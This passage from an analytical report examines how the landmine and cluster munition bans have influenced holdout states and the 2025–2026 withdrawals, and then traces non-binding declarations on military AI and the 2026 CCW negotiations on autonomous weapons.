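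Casualty figures are a poor guide to the treaty's influence, because casualties can rise even after a country stops using mines. Mines and unexploded ordnance caused at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly attributes the total to new use, production and acquisition. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891 casualties, which fits that explanation. But Syria's casualties rose by more than half to 1,602, largely because civilians were returning to land that earlier fighting had contaminated.

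Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) lists 17 countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, none of which has joined the ban. Fewer than 17 have working factories, since the list includes the United States, whose last manufacturer had left the business years before. The researchers found new production in Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea.

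Israel shows how easily production can resume. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, and five years later it signed the contract to supply the United States. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the Monitor found evidence of new Israeli production. Since the halt lasted only until the next large order, it looks more like the result of a lack of customers than a response to stigma.

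Trade between holdouts has also revived. North Korean cluster munitions were fired in Ukraine in 2025, but it was unclear at first whether North Korean troops had used them or Russia had acquired them. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports evidence that North Korea supplied Russia, though the timing of the deliveries remains unclear. Its researchers could not verify allegations that Israel had used cluster munitions in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories since 2023, or that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran in 2026.

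Members of the cluster munition ban have a much better record. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a member using, producing or transferring the weapons since joining. The treaty may have restrained its members, but the countries that joined may also have been the ones that had little use for the weapons.

### Stigma or falling military demand?

In a 1996 article titled *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments often keep their treaties because they agree to little that they would not have done anyway. Similarly, a country outside a mine ban that stops laying mines may have concluded that artillery and sensors work better, and its behaviour would look the same if it had stopped because other governments disapproved.

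In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty most states support changes what governments expect of one another, so that even a great power outside it comes under pressure to follow its rules or justify breaking them. This fits the American record, since the United States has repeatedly issued landmine policies that borrow from the treaty. But Bower's case studies can trace how officials reasoned more easily than they can show what those officials would have done without a treaty.

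Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) claims that the landmine stigma reaches "far beyond States Parties alone". Attendance at the treaty's meetings offers some support. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) lists fourteen countries outside the treaty as observers at its annual meeting in December 2025, including India, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Lebanon. Lebanon joined the treaty five months later. But Myanmar also attended while its army was laying mines, so attendance is weak evidence of restraint. The United States, Russia and China are not listed as observers.

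Timing can rule out some claims that a ban changed a state's behavior. Congress barred American mine exports in 1992, five years before the mine ban treaty existed, so the treaty could not have caused that decision. Campaigners were already active and may have influenced Congress.

Spending on substitutes is more revealing, because an army that no longer needs a weapon has no reason to pay for a replacement. The United States developed a new rocket warhead to replace cluster munitions that failed its 1 percent standard, so it evidently still wanted to hit targets spread over a wide area. This does not prove that stigma caused the switch, since unexploded submunitions also endanger soldiers advancing across them.

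A statistical test would need a similar weapon that the treaty does not cover. Anti-tank mines are the obvious candidate, because changes in warfare that make one kind of mine less useful might well affect the other. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, would be:

effect of the ban = change in use of antipersonnel mines − change in use of anti-tank mines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of non-members using antipersonnel mines fell from 12 to 5 after the treaty, while the number using anti-tank mines fell from 12 to 9. Falling demand would explain three of the seven countries that stopped using antipersonnel mines, and the ban might explain the other four. This would hold only if demand for both weapons would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The comparison would also need reliable figures from before 1999, when Landmine Monitor first appeared, and records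 of anti-tank mine use, which gets much less scrutiny.

The American mines photographed in Iran in March 2026 were all anti-tank mines, although American policy by then also allowed antipersonnel mines. If the photographs reflect what the aircraft dropped, someone chose to leave out antipersonnel mines. The reason could have been concern about stigma or a judgment that the targets were vehicles, and only the planning documents would show which.

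Internal government documents would be the best evidence of how a ban affected any state outside it. The strongest sign of stigma would be a commander who asked for an available weapon and was refused because using it would be politically damaging. If the request was refused because the weapon would not work, or if no one asked for it, that would support the sceptics. The leaked American cables on cluster munitions come close to showing stigma, since officials worried that allied publics would restrict what American forces could do. But the cables concern the political consequences of using the weapon alongside allies and do not record a decision to give it up.

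### Nuclear policy and investment

The claims for the nuclear ban are more modest, and the evidence is weaker. No nuclear-armed state has cited the treaty as its reason for cutting its arsenal. Campaigners point instead to investors. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies involved in making nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. It dropped tobacco companies at the same time, which suggests a wider ethical review in which the treaty was at most one influence. When a fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, so the manufacturer loses money only if enough investors avoid it that borrowing or issuing shares becomes more expensive, which is unlikely for companies with long government contracts.

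### The countries that left

| Country | Treaty | Step taken | Legal position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | Cluster munition ban | Exit took effect in March 2025 | Free to acquire and use cluster munitions |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmine ban | Exits took effect in December 2025 | Free to make and use antipersonnel mines |
| Finland | Landmine ban | Gave notice in July 2025; exit took effect in January 2026 | The same |
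| Poland | Landmine ban | Exit took effect on 20 February 2026 | The same |
| Ukraine | Landmine ban | Declared a suspension from 17 July 2025 | Still a member; other members reject the suspension |

Lithuania said it left the cluster munition ban because security in its region had worsened, and all five countries that left the landmine ban gave much the same reason. All of them left in peacetime, so the rule that keeps a country at war bound by the treaty did not apply. They are still bound by the general laws of war and by the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which requires them to record minefields and to fence and mark those containing long-lived antipersonnel mines.

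Finland has given the most detail about how it will use its new freedom. Its armed forces want to buy a million antipersonnel mines from Finnish companies, with production starting in 2028. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, described the plan to the news agency STT in a report that Demokraatti published as *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The budget is about €100 million, or roughly €100 a mine. Some mines would sit on or under the ground and explode when stepped on, while others would hang above ground, for example on a tree, and explode when someone pulled a tripwire. Finland had both kinds until it gave them up in 2012. Mikkonen said that the army would lay no live mines in peacetime and would know where to find them after a war. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland also plans to start production and that the two countries together intend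 to make millions of mines.

Finland's purchase of mines is some of the best evidence that the treaty had a real effect. Finland started preparing to buy them only when its exit took effect in January 2026, though its military reasons were already strong by 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Military demand had evidently returned before the exit, but treaty membership kept Finland from acting on it.

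The treaty also still affects Finland, which left it in January 2026. According to Demokraatti, Finland has to buy mines at home partly because few foreign suppliers are available. Most of its partners remain members and cannot make them. The article names the United States, South Korea and Israel as non-members from which Finland has bought military equipment, but the first two have had their own restrictions on mine exports since the 1990s. Finland therefore expects to wait about two years before its factories start producing. This effect of other countries' membership may not last. About half a dozen Finnish companies could make the mines, and Mikkonen thought that Poland and the Baltic states might want to buy from them.

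The exits have revived the problem of joint operations, this time with small states outside the treaty and larger allies inside it. Canada, Germany and Britain lead the NATO forces stationed in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia, and all three are still bound by the landmine ban. German troops working with a Lithuanian army that used cluster munitions could rely on Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty. The landmine ban has no such clause, so if the Lithuanians laid antipersonnel mines, Berlin would have to decide whether helping to plan a defence built around a minefield counted as assistance.

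### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave the landmine ban while at war, so it told the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty's operation from 17 July. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their meeting that December, which Ukraine did not attend, the members said that the treaty applied during armed conflict and did not allow suspension. Their reading is persuasive, because a right to suspend in wartime would make the restriction on wartime withdrawal almost meaningless.

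The Mine Ban Treaty's members imposed no penalty. Transcend Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* reported that they urged Ukraine to return to the treaty's procedures and invited it to keep talking to the treaty's officials. They also recorded that Ukraine and Greece had missed their deadlines for destroying old mine stocks. Greece reported that it had destroyed more than 81,000 mines in five months and sent over 260,000 to Croatia for destruction. As of December 2026, Ukraine still maintained that the treaty was suspended, and Global Rift reported that Canada, the UN and legal experts disagreed.

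### Fear of Russia compared with pressure from Washington

In October 2020 the United States sent a letter asking governments to leave the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none did. The countries that left the landmine ban did so without such a request. They border Russia or lie close to it, and they had watched it use mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Mikkonen said Finland left partly because of what Ukrainians had told it about different types of mine and their effects in the war.

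American conduct may have made it easier for the five governments to leave the landmine ban. The United States had been sending cluster munitions to Ukraine since 2023, and in November 2024 it announced that it would send mines, four months before the Polish and Baltic defence ministers recommended leaving the ban. A government worried about its reputation could point out that an ally had already decided these weapons were acceptable in a defensive war. But the Pentagon memorandum that loosened American landmine policy cannot have prompted the decision, because it came in December 2025, after all five governments had made it.

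Campaigners also suspect that one exit encouraged the next. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, said in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) that Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition ban had already affected the landmine treaty, and warned of a "wider domino effect". The order of events fits this account, but fear of Russia could have caused both decisions independently. Withdrawals by countries far from Russia would be better evidence of a domino effect, but there had been none by late 2026.

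## Voluntary declarations on responsible military AI

No treaty covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The United States has opposed such a treaty and has proposed several sets of non-binding principles, first in the CCW and then outside it. These resemble the cluster munition protocol it promoted until 2011, except that the protocol would have been binding.

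### American principles and calls for a treaty

In December 2021 an American delegate to the CCW rejected a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a joint list of principles and good practices. Most of the list covered how the existing laws of war apply to these weapons, so a government that accepted those laws would have given up little by agreeing to it.

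On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Eight days later, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Caribbean governments repeated the call that September, and West African governments made their own in April 2024.

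Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed a revised Declaration. The same day, a UN committee approved the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted in favour.

### What the Political Declaration contains

The final text has ten measures that states "should" implement. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, printed it with a commentary. Steene was a Pentagon official who had helped develop it. Under the main measures, states should:

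- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" applications, including weapons;
- train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and not to trust them blindly;
- give each system a well-defined use, and test it for that use throughout its life;
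- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The scope is much wider than autonomous weapons and includes software for intelligence analysis, payroll and promotions. The measure on bias covers only "unintended" bias, because an army might deliberately design a promotion system to favour officers with scarce technical skills.

The Declaration does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. A state's own defence personnel must be able to audit its systems, but Steene and Jenks explained that this gives outsiders no right to audit them. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each state decides for itself what is appropriate.

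The February version went further on nuclear weapons, calling for states to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, notes that the November version dropped this clause. The United States had not abandoned the idea, since it accepted similar wording at a summit in Seoul the following year.

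By 13 November 2023, 45 states had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. By the time the State Department hosted the endorsing states' first full meeting in March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

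Just Security reports that the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. The other endorsing states could continue without the United States, but the State Department had convened the meetings, and no other government seems to have taken over.

### The three summits

The Hague summit was the first of three on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and each summit produced a non-binding text separate from the American Declaration.

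| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main content | Invites states to write national strategies and principles | Human control over nuclear weapons use; compliance with national and international law | 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight |
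| Endorsing states | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 on the day, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |

Early reports slightly overstated the drop in support. Waldersee's Reuters report from the last day in A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, counted 40. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, still fewer than at either earlier summit.

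The texts did not become steadily stricter. An independent commission set up after the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS found none of these in the A Coruña text. Governments would share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

### Why the United States and China declined in 2026

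Waldersee gives no official reason from either government, so any explanation has to rest on what they did and said elsewhere.

The American refusal fits a broader change of policy. According to Just Security, the United States had objected to deciding the future of AI at the UN, arguing that this violated national sovereignty and would stifle innovation. The sovereignty argument applied only weakly to the summits, which were held outside the UN and produced non-binding texts, but the concern about innovation applied more directly. Both powers also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. That suggests Washington had lost interest before the final wording was presented.

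China's refusals are harder to explain. It may have declined to endorse the Seoul text because of the nuclear clause, but two months later President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which left out the nuclear recommendation. China has long said that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, which may have made it reluctant to endorse texts from summits run by American allies, although it had endorsed the one from The Hague.

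Rivalry gives the United States and China a reason not to endorse such declarations. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself more than its adversaries do. In 2023 each power could see the other endorsing the text. By 2026 China had refused once and the United States had let its own Declaration lapse, so neither could expect its signature to restrain the other.

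Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign. US allies had just been through a dispute over the possible annexation of Greenland, and a government unsure of its standing with the United States might avoid a text that the US had refused.

The Spanish list is mixed evidence for this explanation. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada, so the tension did not deter the largest allies. Poland and the three Baltic states did not sign, and few allies depend more on American protection from Russia. But Finland, which also borders Russia and left the landmine ban in the same months as those four, did sign. The four may also have wanted to develop drones for their own defence without restrictions.

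Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. This would explain why countries outside the transatlantic dispute hesitated.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States kept a national policy on autonomous weapons while it withdrew from shared principles. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it with an updated version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three weeks before the United States unveiled the Political Declaration.

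The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems are exempt from these reviews, such as those that defend a crewed ship or a base from attack while an operator supervises them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

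According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the Declaration, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Declaration's measure on senior oversight likewise makes someone responsible for approving a weapon without ruling any weapon out.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. A revision could therefore cut the directive's reviews, tighten its technical requirements, or do some of both.

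Some Democrats in Congress feared the first outcome. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried and expected the armed forces to want reliable weapons whatever the policy required. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported both views and quoted a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates the requirement, since a commander can exercise "appropriate" judgment when activating a weapon, before it has selected a target.

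The deadline was 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, though it had gone ahead with a new command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

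Congress may make part of it permanent. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the review process into law. It would also require ways for an operator to intervene or stop a system, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted the restrictions into its base text, and the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

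In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch doubts that the Pentagon will uphold meaningful safeguards. It cites the Pentagon's refusal in February to accept a ban by the AI company Anthropic on using the company's products in fully autonomous weapons. The refusal shows that the Pentagon did not want a supplier setting its limits, but it is weaker evidence about the limits the Pentagon would set for itself.

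### Were the declarations counter-offers?

The best evidence that the United States offered non-binding rules to avoid binding ones is from December 2021, when its delegate proposed a code of conduct while rejecting a treaty. The Declaration came as support for a treaty was growing. It also shifted the discussion from whether to prohibit certain weapons to how to manage military AI in general. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that policymakers have paid increasing attention to this broader question since 2023, after years of concentrating on autonomous weapons.

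Timing alone is weak evidence that the United States was responding to calls for a ban. The Pentagon signed its first directive on autonomous weapons two days after Human Rights Watch published a report in November 2012 calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A directive takes longer than two days to write and clear, so the department must have already been working on it for its own reasons. The Declaration drew on that directive and on ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and officials might have wanted other armies to follow the same practices even if no one had proposed a treaty. The Declaration is also explicitly "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

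Many governments evidently saw no conflict between endorsing a declaration and seeking a treaty. Austria has led the diplomatic campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it also endorsed the Declaration and agreed to help chair a working group. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013 and endorsed the A Coruña text. For such governments, a declaration can be a first step toward a treaty, or just a useful measure while talks drag on.

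The summits are a poor example of a great power's counter-offer, because the Netherlands and South Korea organised them, not the United States. The two countries later sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI too. Both are American allies, but the summits continued after the United States lost interest. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, described the series as "at an inflection point" because UN discussions of military AI were growing.

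The refusals of 2026 are a problem for any theory that great powers routinely offer voluntary rules to head off binding ones. Support for a treaty had not faded. In September 2025, 42 states jointly argued in the CCW for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. If that pressure were enough to make the United States seek a voluntary alternative, it should have welcomed the A Coruña text, which would have committed it to little. It refused to sign, and in September 2026 its diplomats in Geneva joined Russia's in deleting safeguards from a CCW draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

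The change of president explains part of this, but Trump's first administration had adopted the Pentagon's ethical principles, so his party's return to power did not by itself rule out voluntary rules. The cluster munition case suggests that the United States offers an alternative only once other states have begun negotiating a ban elsewhere, since it backed talks in the CCW only after the Oslo Process had begun. In February 2026 no group of states had started a breakaway process for autonomous weapons, and Washington could still block a treaty in the CCW, so it had little need to offer anything. If such a process began and the United States still proposed no alternative, the evidence against the theory would be much stronger.

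## The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Members of the CCW met twice in Geneva in late 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia each had a veto. In September, government experts agreed on what an instrument might contain. In November, the members had to decide whether to negotiate it as a treaty. Both powers pushed for weaker texts, but neither blocked an agreement at either meeting. By the end of the year, the members had agreed to two more years of talks but had not committed to binding rules.

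### The expert meeting in September

The experts worked under a 2023 mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let them discuss rules without first deciding whether the rules would be binding. The Dutch chair kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

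On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a new draft without a paragraph that had dealt partly with manufacturing. The deletion appears in a machine transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the verb "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

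Most American allies who spoke that day liked the draft. South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood, and Australia and Japan broadly supported it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil and Belgium warned against diluting it further. Russia welcomed "another step in the right direction" but wanted more changes. The American delegate called the remaining work of stating the law accurately "really a technical exercise". The chair moved the most disputed paragraphs, including those on the human role, to an informal session that evening.

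On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, The Washington Post reported on 26 September. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised the report, the two delegations removed:

- language requiring autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
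- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account when using them;
- a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions. It found that the final report no longer mentioned the weapons' design and development, or the explainability and traceability that would help investigators establish how a system chose a target and who was responsible. The report also referred only to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, while earlier drafts had referred to international law in general.

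Comparing the drafts shows what was removed but not who demanded the cuts. The evidence for who did comes mainly from the Post's anonymous sources, and neither government answered the Post's questions. But on the last day of the talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) also identified the two countries as the main obstacles. The paragraph on manufacturing was removed before the final day, by the chair's own decision.

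The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argued in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover more equipment. For example, a missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon under the earlier wording. Sensors and software that only feed information into an attack might count under the new one. The chair said the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the experts broadened the definition while weakening the duties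 attached to it.

The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries had. A team of that size can take turns through a 15-hour session, draft alternatives and check each one against the rest of the text. But the consensus rule allowed a single diplomat to block the report, so the extra lawyers probably did more to shape the wording than to give the two countries leverage.

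The UN cameras were off during the closed talks and civil society observers had to leave, so neither government had to defend in public the removal of human review of targets. The day before, the American delegate had called the remaining work technical. Privacy can also help governments compromise, and the chair had moved the hardest paragraphs to an informal session because he expected more progress there.

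The adopted text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, and it restricts systems that cannot operate lawfully. Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

### Two proposed timetables and a vote in New York

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol over 25 days in 2027, with a draft due that year. Most of the detail on what followed comes from Magnus Løvold, a treaty supporter who writes a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) predicted that the United States and Russia would seek voluntary measures, a consensus requirement and no firm deadline.

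On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the review conference committee handling the subject, released a slower plan. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027, another 15 in 2028, and a "draft protocol" by the end.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2025 text asked the CCW only to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It won 156 votes in committee, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). Support therefore grew slightly as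 the request became firmer, although the United States, which had voted in favour in 2023, voted against.

The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Midway through the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is still equal to about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, but some governments that voted for negotiations in New York may have resisted a binding result in Geneva.

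### Russia's objection to the agenda

The review conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas because Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Its main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak in a single segment at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and the segment to stop if any member complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two powers were not working together on everything.

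Russia raised the dispute again on the first day of the conference, and the members got around its veto by holding informal talks. These talks excluded observers, including the EU, so Russia still kept its critics out of the discussion.

The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reports by NPR and Politico, cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. It reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol.

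In September, France and South Korea were ready to accept the experts' text, and France stressed that it was not a treaty. Their positions in November suggest that part of the September consensus depended on leaving the text's legal status open. Several allies were also reluctant, so the United States did not have to oppose a binding protocol alone.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the shorter, one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which drafters use to mark wording that is still in dispute. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes until early Saturday:

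| Time | Task | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 October | Negotiate | A "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
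| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, with no agreed content or legal status |

The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate", because a protocol would be binding, while an instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Governments can "elaborate" a treaty. The General Assembly used that verb in its 2019 mandate for the Russian-proposed talks that produced the UN convention on cybercrime, but that mandate named a convention as the goal.

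The last two changes, made between about 2:00 and 3:30 on Saturday morning, reportedly came from Russia, which objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected a bargaining tactic, since a diplomat who claims to have no authority to concede can leave the others to make all the concessions. The American position by then is less clear, but the United States could let Russia raise objections that suited both countries.

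A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts' mandate was expiring, so without a new decision the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons. But an open failure would have strengthened the case for negotiating elsewhere. Russia and the United States avoided that failure by agreeing to a vague mandate, which gave hesitant governments a reason to stay.

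### A "significant achievement" or two lost years

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the former ICAN head who founded Lex International, said the members were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

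Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and requires a report by 2028, three years sooner than the United States had proposed. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

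The campaigners have the better argument about binding rules. The United States and Russia can each block the experts' report in 2028, and even if they accept it, they can refuse to turn it into a protocol. The new wording is also vaguer than the CCW's 2007 mandate to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, and those talks ended in 2011 without a protocol.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

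On 21 November, Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for rules on AI, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The wording suggests the General Assembly, though he did not name it. Løvold likewise wrote that states would have to pursue rules elsewhere. By early December, no government appears to have publicly proposed a new forum or offered to host talks.

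If supporters stay in the CCW until 2028, any rules it adopts could apply to states that are developing these weapons, since its members include the United States, Russia and Israel. Supporters could also build on a text that every member accepted in September. But the talks could fail again, possibly before they reach the substance, since Russia has shown that it can hold up a meeting over its agenda. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. If states wait until 2028, more armies may have bought and trained with such weapons, and would have more to give up.

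Supporters might also face a weak protocol. Unlike the states that rejected the cluster munition protocol in 2011, they have no stronger treaty to fall back on, so they would have to choose between weak rules and none.

A majority of the General Assembly could call a negotiating conference, as it did for the nuclear ban, and no state could veto the text. More than 60 UN members outside the CCW could also take part. The First Committee normally votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn, so the next regular opportunity would be in late 2027, when the CCW talks would be halfway through. The 163 states that voted in October asked for negotiations in the CCW, and some might oppose moving the talks. The military powers could boycott the conference, as they did in 2017, and American allies might join the boycott.

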